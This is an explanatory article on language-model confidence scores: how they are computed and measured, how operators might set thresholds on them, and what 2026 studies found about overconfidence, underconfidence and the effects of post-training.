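# Confidence scores from language models as a guide for operators, and their limits

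## What is a confidence score, and what is an operator meant to learn from it?

A confidence score is a number attached to a language model's output that represents the probability that the output is correct. Organisations use language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, to recommend such things as a course of treatment, a reading of an intelligence report or a repair to a network. The operator is the person who must accept, reject or check the recommendation. Operators rarely have time to retrace how a model reached its advice, so a percentage beside the advice looks useful.

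Suppose a monitoring assistant sends a network engineer this message: "The packet loss on the Leeds link comes from a failing optical module. Replace the module. 92% confident." The 92% might be the probability that the whole message is right, that the module is failing, or that a new module will stop the packet loss. The engineer cares about the last of these. The three probabilities can differ because the module may be failing while a damaged cable causes most of the loss, in which case replacing the module would achieve very little.

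The engineer also can't easily work out one of these probabilities from another. Many assistants now work in several steps (searching logs, testing an explanation, then proposing a repair) and may attach a score to each. If two steps each succeed 92% of the time and their failures are independent, both succeed about 85% of the time. If the failures always coincide, the figure is 92%, and if they never coincide, it is 84%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a more extreme case, in which both steps depend on the same coin toss. A score of 50% for each step is then exactly right, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the true chance of finishing the job is 50% if both steps need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. Multiplying the scores can also mislead when an assistant can notice a failed step and try again, because the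 job can still succeed after a failure.

### How the scores are made

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) points out that nothing the model computes while generating an answer is the probability that the whole answer is correct. Somebody has to construct that number, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, compares 27 methods for doing so.

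The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. The prompt tells the model to state the probability that its answer is correct, and a program reads the number from the text. Papers call this number verbalized confidence; a plainer name is stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had models give a best guess followed by a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question and, when these did not add up to 1, divided each by their sum.

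Researchers disagree about what a stated confidence represents. It need not obey the rules of probability. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, cite earlier findings that a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, on a second run, a different answer with 95%. In their own tests of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, stated confidence was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones until the model had written out some reasoning. They concluded that the model has no ready-made estimate and that the number summarizes the alternatives that came up during the reasoning. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, reached a different view by altering the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They copied the activity at the position just after a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence answer.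 The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in that run had not changed. Activity at that position also accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities could not explain. This evidence is more direct than that of Podolak and Verma, who inferred the absence of an estimate from one model's poor results on 270 questions. Both findings could hold, since a model might have an internal estimate that is a bad guide to the truth.

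Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, rather than taken from the model's own report. Suppose the answer "optical module" consists of three tokens, "optical", "mod" and "ule", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99. Their product is 0.53. A product shrinks with every extra token, so long answers would always look doubtful. The usual remedy is the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product, which gives 0.81. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remark that this correction for length has some practical success and little theoretical justification. The example shows why it may be a problem, since most of the doubt is in the first token, where the model could have named some other part, but the last token raises the average even though it only finishes a word.

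How useful the average is also depends on which tokens go into it. Alves and Vermeersch had a small model return its answer inside a fixed template. Token confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well when they averaged over the answer alone, but much less well when they included the template and the longer explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses a shortcut for multiple-choice questions, taking the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaling them to add up to 1. The shortcut fails when a model reasons before it answers because, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes, probabilities at the first token do not measure the probability of the answer the model eventually writes.

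The P(True) method turns the rating into a multiple-choice question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had the model answer a question. They then showed it the question and the proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model gives to option A. In a variant, the prompt also lists several of the model's own attempts. For a question about the third president of the United States, the prompt listed James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, then asked for a rating of Monroe. Adding the list clearly improved the ratings for short answers, but helped less for long ones. Without worked examples in the prompt, these 2022 models gave poorly calibrated ratings, mostly near 50%.

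Token confidence can be low even when a model strongly favors one answer, because different wordings of that answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split the probability. P(True) avoids this weakness. Agreement scores also address it, by running the same question several times and counting how often the answers match in meaning. Podolak and Verma illustrate the method with the question of where Charles Babbage was born. Five answers are Cambridge and two are London, so the agreement score for Cambridge is five out of seven, or 71%. Babbage was born in London, so the most common answer can be wrong. With few runs the scores are coarse; four runs allow only 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

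Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, uses the whole spread of answers instead of the share of the winner. They sampled ten answers to each question. A second language model then sorted these into clusters, placing two answers together if each implied the other in the context of the question. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in a cluster *c* gives the probability P(*c*) of that meaning, and the semantic entropy is

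−Σ P(*c*) log P(*c*),

summed over the clusters. It is zero when all answers mean the same and grows as they scatter. Babbage's five and two give 0.86 bits, where an even split between two cities would give 1. Entropy is therefore not a percentage, and a high value means low confidence, so a designer who wants to print "92%" on a screen has to convert it first.

The sorting involves judgement. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave just 1998. The procedure treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable. For longer texts, they split the text into single claims and, for each one, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answered those questions afresh, and each claim received the average entropy of its questions. This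 would at least attach the engineer in Leeds's number to a definite claim. But agreement measures stability, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time gets the highest score.

The scores an organisation can use depend on what the model's supplier exposes. Stated confidence, agreement counts and a "discrete" version of semantic entropy need only the model's text. The discrete version replaces P(*c*) with the share of sampled answers in each cluster, and it performed about as well as the original in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Token confidence, P(True) and the original form of semantic entropy need token probabilities, which most deployed models do not expose, according to Kumaran and colleagues. Alves and Vermeersch trained small additional scorers on answers already marked right or wrong. Their best scorer uses the model's internal state, which only someone who runs the model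 can access, but they also built versions that use only text.

Methods that work from text can use many tokens. In Podolak and Verma's comparison, semantic entropy used about fourteen times as many as a stated confidence given without reasoning. Some methods combine stated confidence with agreement between runs. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), the score is the average stated confidence over the runs that reached the majority answer. An operator who sees "92%" may therefore be looking at a number the model wrote, an average of token probabilities, or the share of runs that agreed (23 out of 25), so the display should name the method.

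### How to measure whether a score is any good

A hypothetical system has issued 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 were correct, and its makers could attach any of three scores to them. Score A gives every recommendation 90%. Score B gives 95% to 800 of them, of which 760 were correct, and 70% to the other 200, of which 140 were correct. Score C gives 99% to the same 800 and 90% to the other 200.

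| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 90% on all 1,000 | 95% on 800, 70% on 200 | 99% on 800, 90% on 200 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.072 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.089 |

A score is calibrated if, for every value *p*, a fraction *p* of the outputs that receive a score of *p* are correct. A and B are both perfectly calibrated. C is not, because its 99% group was correct 95% of the time and its 90% group only 70% of the time.

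A reliability diagram shows this by plotting average confidence (horizontal axis) against accuracy (vertical axis), with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. Confidence exceeds accuracy at points below the line and falls short of it at points above. Score A would appear as one point on the line, B as two points on the line and C as two points below it. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) presents its results in this form.

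The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, ignoring sign and weighting each group by its size. For C that is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.072. Real scores take many values, so analysts must first group them into bins, and they bin them in different ways. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width plus an extra one for scores of exactly 100%, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method ranks best.

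ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. Overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, does. C's average confidence is 97.2% and its accuracy is 90%, so its overconfidence is 7.2 percentage points. This equals its ECE because both groups' scores are too high. If one group's scores had been too high and the other's too low, the gaps would have partly cancelled in the overconfidence but not in the ECE.

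A calibrated score can still be useless for telling cases apart. A is the extreme example, because it gives only the system's track record and no information about the recommendation at hand. Discrimination is the ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones, and it is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

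The 900 correct and 100 wrong recommendations form 90,000 such pairs. Under score B, the correct recommendation has the higher score in 45,600 of them, the two tie in 38,800, and the wrong one has the higher score in 5,600. Counting half the ties gives 65,000 out of 90,000, or 0.72. Under A, every pair is a tie, which gives 0.5, the same as guessing. C ranks the recommendations in the same order as B, so it has the same AUROC even though its labels are inflated. This ordering also makes C easier to repair than A. Someone with the past results could turn C into B by relabelling 99% as 95% and 90% as 70%. Relabelling A would not pick out the errors, because every recommendation has the same score.

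The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating good cases from bad, plus a constant that depends only on the overall accuracy. With 90% accuracy the constant is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090, which is A's whole score because its penalty and credit are both zero. B has a credit of 0.010 and no penalty, so its score is 0.080. C has the same credit but a penalty of about 0.009, so its score is about 0.089. That is slightly better than the perfectly calibrated A, so an operator cannot tell from a Brier score alone whether the percentages mean what they appear to mean.

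Papers do not all use "calibration" to mean the same thing. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for instance, uses it for the ability to rank outcomes, which most papers call discrimination. A buyer who hears that a model is "well calibrated" therefore needs to ask which of the two the supplier measured.

### Acting, checking and comparing

The most demanding use of a score is deciding whether to act on a recommendation. The operator sets a threshold and follows any recommendation that scores above it without further checks. The right threshold depends on the effort of checking and the harm done by acting on wrong advice. Suppose that a check takes the engineer ten minutes and always catches an error, while acting on wrong advice wastes 50 minutes. If a recommendation is correct with probability *p*, acting on it unchecked wastes (1 − *p*) × 50 minutes on average. That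 is less than ten minutes whenever *p* is above 80%, so the threshold should be 80%. Lin and colleagues trace rules of this kind to a 1970 paper by Chow.

When the threshold is applied to the 1,000 recommendations, all of them pass under score A, and the 100 errors take up 5,000 minutes. Under B, 800 pass and 200 are checked. The 800 include 40 errors, which take up 2,000 minutes, and the checks take another 2,000, for a total of 4,000. Under C, all the recommendations pass again and the total returns to 5,000 minutes. An engineer who trusted C's percentages would have expected 28 errors instead of the actual 100. Deciding whether to act therefore requires both calibration, to put the threshold in the right place, and discrimination, to make a threshold useful.

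Even with a calibrated score, a threshold can discard many correct answers if the score is only modestly good at separating them from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose score has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% requires discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

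A score must also take enough different values to give an operator a choice of thresholds. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the confidence the model stated with its answer tied for the lowest ECE of all the methods, at 0.07. But it took only eight distinct values over 10,705 answers, and a threshold of 50% accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. This is the same pattern as score A, and a buyer who looked only at the ECE would have missed it. The experiment used one small model and almost entirely questions whose answers appear in a given passage, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

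Deciding which cases to check first is easier, because only the order matters. If the engineer has time to check 200 of the 1,000 recommendations and starts with the lowest scores, B and C both lead to the same 200 cases, which contain 60 of the 100 errors. A gives no order, so the engineer would have to pick at random and would find about 20 errors. C's inflated percentages do no harm here as long as nobody reads them as percentages, and even a semantic entropy in bits would work.

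Operators, or the people who buy systems for them, may also want to use scores to compare systems, but common measures of calibration mix confidence with accuracy. Suppose two systems both attach 95% confidence to everything they produce. One is right 90% of the time and has an ECE of 0.05, while the other is right 80% of the time and has an ECE of 0.15. The first looks better calibrated, although both assign confidence in exactly the same way. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier score has the same problem. One remedy it proposes is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which kept a median of 78% of the questions in its experiments. Under such controls, models that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse.

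This matters most to someone who wants to know which model is better at judging its own answers. The uncorrected ECE is still useful to an operator who has to use one of the two systems, because it measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on cases like those in the test. The operator should also see accuracy as a separate figure, along with some measure of what the system recommends. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), the model Jev had the best Brier score of five models on two medical benchmarks. Yet on one of them it ranked fourth at choosing the right action, and it rarely chose to ask for clarification. When asked separately whether information was missing, it flagged nearly every case that needed clarification, but also many that did not.

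## How closely do current models' scores match their accuracy?

The gap between a model's confidence scores and its accuracy ranges from almost zero to more than 50 percentage points, and a single model can vary this much from one task to another. Between August and November 2026, researchers published tests of recent models on unsolved mathematics, satellite images, financial documents and portraits. Nearly all of these tests used stated confidence, so they provide little evidence about token confidence or agreement scores.

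### Predicting success before the work begins

The widest gap between scores and accuracy comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model had to include only conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. On 12 August 2026 it gave each one a probability of success, and it worked on the list until 1 September, using web search, numerical computation and several copies of itself in parallel. A computer checked the resulting proofs.

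The main analysis excluded thirteen conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its scores, three turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions, and the model answered two only because the list's wording left out a condition. The model solved nine of the other 87, or 10.3%. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% for every problem.

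| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

These figures may overstate the model's general overconfidence, because the model chose the problems. Such a choice would not make a perfectly calibrated score look overconfident, because that score matches accuracy at every level. But it can have this effect when a score is too high on some problems and too low on others, so that the errors cancel out on average. Suppose a model can solve 35% of all problems, and gives a score of 60% to a random half of them and 10% to the other half. Its average confidence is 35%, the same as its accuracy. In the first half alone, however, its confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 35%. A model that searches a whole field for promising problems will likewise tend to pick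 the ones it has overrated.

The 51-point gap was therefore measured on a shortlist, and the gap across all open conjectures could be smaller. Operators often deal with shortlists too. If an assistant considers twenty possible causes of packet loss and shows the engineer in Leeds only the highest-scoring one, that score has been selected in a similar way.

The successes were also not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The 10.3% is therefore less certain than it would be with 87 independent cases, but the added uncertainty is hardly enough to close the gap.

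The scores partly predicted which problems the model would solve, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved nine problems in all, including four of the 17 rated at 75% or more. That is a success rate of 24%, against 7% for the rest. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones, but not to treat the percentages as the actual chances of success.

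*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line) to forecast how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them in separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast was too high for 83% of the tasks and was typically off by a factor of 3.8. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also overestimated the time for most tasks, and were typically off by factors of 2.9 and 2.6. A forecast in minutes is not a confidence score, but Sol's results make it hard to blame general optimism for its expecting to solve far more mathematical conjectures than it did, because it also expected ordinary tasks to take longer than they did.

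### The same score from different models

*EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on satellite data from 56 sites, some of it going back to 1984. The models had to work out how the land had changed, using code and an image viewer, and give a confidence score with every answer. Each model attempted each of the 226 answerable questions three times. Some questions, such as whether the vegetation has become greener, can be answered by applying a formula to the data, while others require the model to map a change, such as the loss of a forest, from the images themselves. The table shows six of the twelve models, with average confidence and then accuracy in the last two columns.

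| Model | Answers scored 90% or more | Share of those that were right | Formula questions | Mapping questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 94% / 92% | 91% / 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.4% | 84.8% | 89% / 83% | 82% / 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 98.9% | 88% / 95% | 82% / 87% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.3% | 96.4% | 88% / 94% | 77% / 80% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.6% | 80.5% | 78% / 79% | 55% / 51% |
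| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 71% / 94% | 63% / 79% |

A score of 90% or more from Google's Gemini 3 Flash means little, since the model gives one to almost every answer. Its answers were right 81% of the time overall and 85% of the time at that level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rarely gives such a score. The table shows that it was right every time it did, but a sample of about 13 answers is also compatible with a true accuracy of around 80%. Its low scores are better evidence that it is underconfident. It gave less than 70% to over a third of its answers, and 79% of those were right, which is close to Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on answers it scored at 90% or more.

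A single confidence threshold does not suit every model. If an organisation set it at 90%, its operators would act on nearly all of Gemini 3 Flash's answers, about one in seven of which would be wrong, and would check nearly all of Opus 5.5's.

The table covers only the questions that a model chose to answer. Models could also reply that the evidence was insufficient, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 39% of its attempts at questions about what was on the ground. Gemini 3 Flash never gave this reply to an answerable question, and it did so in only 5 of 36 attempts at twelve further questions where the evidence was insufficient. Some of the difference between models therefore comes from whether they respond to doubtful cases with a low score, a refusal or neither.

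High scores also differed in meaning when models searched financial documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, wrote 41 questions of the kind a junior analyst might get, such as whether a fund's rules allow it to add to a position. One leading model from each of six companies answered every question three times with only the relevant files to hand, and three times with a full folder in which most files were irrelevant. These are the answers that the models scored at 90 or more out of 100 when they had the full folder:

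| Model | Average score of these answers | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4 | 81% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 97.4 | 78% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 94.0 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.5 | 89% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.1 | 92% |

The three models with the highest confidence scores were right least often, so a buyer who compared the models by confidence would have picked the least accurate ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of the scale was the most extreme. Given only the relevant files, it scored all 123 of its answers at 90 or more, and 83% of them were right.

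The better-calibrated models were overconfident when they gave scores just below 90. With the full folder, answers that Fable 5 scored between 80 and 89 were right 65% of the time, and answers that Qwen3.8-Max scored in that range were right 58% of the time. Each percentage is based on about 25 answers, so it could easily be off by 15 points or more.

The answers were also marked imperfectly. The marking program looked for expected wording and could reject "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". When Sánchez allowed for such variants, 46 of about 1,470 marks changed, all from wrong to right. This raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, which is small compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 17 points, but the effect may differ between models. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. The study supports the claim that several leading models make many errors at very high confidence. It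 does not support a ranking of the six models, and Sánchez declines to give one.

### Harder questions

Michael and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how difficulty affects confidence. They registered their analysis plan in advance and tested eleven models, the newest from 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right. But all except the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on school-level science questions and reading comprehension, where the models did very well.

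Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence when they are easy enough. Logic puzzles and science questions differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. It gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A 20-year margin is easy for a man who has reached 80, while a 1-year margin is very hard when the model knows only the person's sex. American life tables supply the true probability for any guess, so researchers can check each stated probability without collecting many right and wrong answers.

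With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, while the true probability was about 10%. With wider margins, they tended to be underconfident. The researchers then measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty, defined as one minus the best probability that any guess could achieve. This slope is 1 if confidence stays the same as the chance of success falls, and 0 if confidence falls just as fast. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with the margin. Its confidence averaged 80%, while the true probability averaged 53%.

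The models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did far better than the ordinary chat models, with an average slope of 0.17 against 0.73. Their average confidence was 53.5%, very close to the true figure of 54.2%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest slope, 0.05. LifeEval is a favourable case because the question itself shows how hard it is to answer, which is not true of a network fault.

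The effect persists in newer models. In the satellite test, all twelve models were less accurate on mapping questions than on formula questions, and all reported lower confidence, but for eleven of them confidence fell by less than accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence dropped by only 3 points while its accuracy dropped by 26, so its overconfidence rose from 2 points to 25. Opus 5.5 was underconfident by 23 points on formula questions and by 16 on mapping questions. For the remaining model, GPT-6.1 Sol, confidence and accuracy fell by about the same amount.

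An operator who checks a system on routine cases before putting it to use may find that its confidence scores match its accuracy, or are even a little low. The scores may still be too high on difficult cases, where the operator is most likely to want guidance.

### Are newer models better calibrated?

A test on faces gives the clearest evidence of how closely models' confidence scores match their accuracy. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models the same 198 portraits, of which a third were photographs and the rest came from two image generators. The models answered "real" or "AI" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers tested 14 models in June 2026 and five new releases about four weeks later.

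Eleven of the 14 June models were overconfident. The most overconfident, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, had an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%, a gap of 29 points. All five July models had an average confidence within 6 points of their accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 0.1 points and GPT-5.6 Luna by 3.3, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the accuracy figure weights real and generated faces equally although the set has twice as many generated faces.

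The 29-point difference between the June and July groups partly reflects which models were in each, so it does not mean that models improved by that much in one month. The June group mixed leading models with small, cheap and openly available ones, whereas the July group consisted of new releases from three companies. Three of the June models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were already slightly underconfident.

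The comparison with the best of the June models is fairer and still shows progress. Kim and colleagues measured how much higher a model's confidence was on right answers than on wrong ones. For most June models the difference was less than 2 points, which is too small to be useful, and the best reached 7.8. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 8.5, Fable 5 reached 9.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna reached 12.4. The lowest Brier score also fell, from 0.098 to 0.070, though some of that drop is due to higher accuracy.

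Fable 5's average confidence was close to its average accuracy, but this doesn't tell an operator that one of its two verdicts on portraits is much more reliable than the other. The model recognised every generated portrait but also called 23% of the real photographs "AI". If real and generated portraits are equally common, these figures mean that its verdict "real" is always right and its verdict "AI" is right about 81% of the time.

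Newer models also differ in how closely their scores match their accuracy. In the satellite test, which ran a few months later, the Claude 5.5 models were underconfident by 15 points or more on both kinds of question, while GPT-6 Sol was within 6 points on both. Underconfidence is usually less dangerous than overconfidence, but operators who rely on underconfident scores will check a lot of correct work.

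### One model on several tasks

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the model's influence from the task's. They tested five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The models judged whether a text contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a failure to follow instructions. The 9,852 texts came from six datasets.

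All five models were overconfident on average, four of them by 4 to 12 points and GPT-6 Luna by 18. Differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and differences between models for 15%. The rest came from particular pairings of model and dataset, and from chance. For example, GPT-6 Luna was 31 points overconfident when checking a text against its source, while the five models averaged 7 points on that task. When its confidence was between 55% and 95%, fewer than half its verdicts were right.

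The 58% and 15% figures should not be treated as a general rule, because they come from five models built for, or used in, the same narrow role, and each kind of error came from only one or two datasets. In the satellite test, the gap between confidence and accuracy on the mapping questions varied widely by model, from 16 points of underconfidence for Opus 5.5 to 27 points of overconfidence for Kimi K2.5. In both studies, an operator would need to know at least the model and the task to interpret a score.

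Both tests included GPT-6 Sol. Liu and colleagues, who used it for comparison, found it 16 points overconfident when judging texts, while in the satellite test it was 3 to 6 points underconfident. The conditions also differed. When judging texts, it had to give a verdict and a probability without any explanation, but in the satellite test it could write code and examine the results before answering.

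GPT-5.6 Sol has taken more of these tests than any other model, so its results best show how much the gap between one model's scores and its accuracy can vary. One row comes from a second test by Sánchez, in which models read values from images of charts.

| Task | Average confidence | Accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | Sánchez |
| Recognising AI-generated portraits | 92.9% | 92.8% | Kim and colleagues |
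| Financial questions, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% | Sánchez |
| Financial questions, full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% | Sánchez |
| Open conjectures (Ultra version) | 61.7% | 10.3% | Khaitan and colleagues |

The last row differs from the others because the model gave those scores before it started work, had picked the problems itself, and was a more powerful version. But the chart and document rows are close to a fair comparison, since one researcher tested the same model in both. At 98% confidence, about 97 in 100 answers on charts were right, while at almost the same confidence, only about 80 in 100 were right on financial documents. An operator who had learned to trust the model on charts could not have told from the score that it was less accurate on the documents.

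### Scores as a ranking

The ranking of answers by confidence score tends to be more reliable than the scores themselves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was underconfident by 25 points on the formula questions in the satellite test, so its percentages were misleading. Yet its AUROC over all the questions it answered was 0.84. GPT-6.1 Terra did slightly better, at 0.85. It gave more than a third of its answers a score of 90% or more, and about one in 200 of those was wrong. Of the answers it scored below 70%, a third were wrong. An operator with scores like these could safely have spent most of the checking time on the low-scoring answers.

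Other models' scores were much less helpful. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Flash had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.67 in the same test. The five decision models averaged between 0.67 and 0.73. They did worst, and were most overconfident, when judging whether a text had followed its instructions. Many current models are thus close to the AUROC of 0.71 in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, where a strict threshold discarded about half of the correct answers.

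Confidence scores can be useful even when they rank cases only modestly well. Liu and colleagues used the most accurate decision model's answers when its confidence was high and passed its least confident cases to a second model, and sometimes on to a third. This raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 points over the best single model for false facts, invented facts and conflicts with a source, at a small fraction of what GPT-6 Sol cost. Accuracy did not improve for contradictions, and it rose by less than one point for failures to follow instructions.

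Ranking answers by confidence helps least with the errors that a model makes at high confidence. When GPT-6 Sol judged texts, it reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts contained 69% of its errors. Someone who checked only the other 12% would miss those errors and find the remaining 31%, about two and a half times as many as a random check of the same size would find.

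## Why are the scores wrong, and why do they change with the way of asking?

Language models tend to be better calibrated before their developers turn them into assistants. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers then reward it for following instructions, giving answers that people like and solving problems correctly. Post-training makes models more useful, but often also overconfident. Other errors come from how a model rates its own work and from the prompt that asks for the score.

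### How training affects confidence

Pretraining penalises false confidence. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, and a model gives 90% to one that turns out to be right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.98, but would be 0.67 if it gave 60% instead.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of this argument. If scaling a group of probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, training has not yet minimized it, so a well-trained model should be roughly calibrated after pretraining. This guarantee is weak because it covers only the total probability of the texts that the model rates as likely. A model could get this total right and still be wrong at particular levels of confidence.

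The best-known evidence that post-training worsens calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Its plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards the model for its answers. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

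*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from 2024 and 2025 on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It also tests the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, which labels text as the user's or the assistant's. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities for the answer letters.

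| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of every model, by 13 points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Accuracy rose by about 4 points with post-training, so worse answers do not explain the higher error.

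The before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of several post-training methods, so it can't identify which one is responsible. One possible cause is training on human preferences. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict those choices, and then train the language model to score highly with it. If people prefer an assured tone, the language model learns to sound assured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct, which supports this explanation. However, post-training doesn't always leave a model overconfident. Several of the 2026 models in the portrait and satellite tests were close to calibrated or underconfident.

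Another possible cause is grading that rewards guessing by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test has 100 questions and a guess has a 20% chance of being right. A model that knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 would score 68 on average, with 32 wrong answers. A model that knows the same 60 and answers "I don't know" to the rest would score 60, with no wrong answers.

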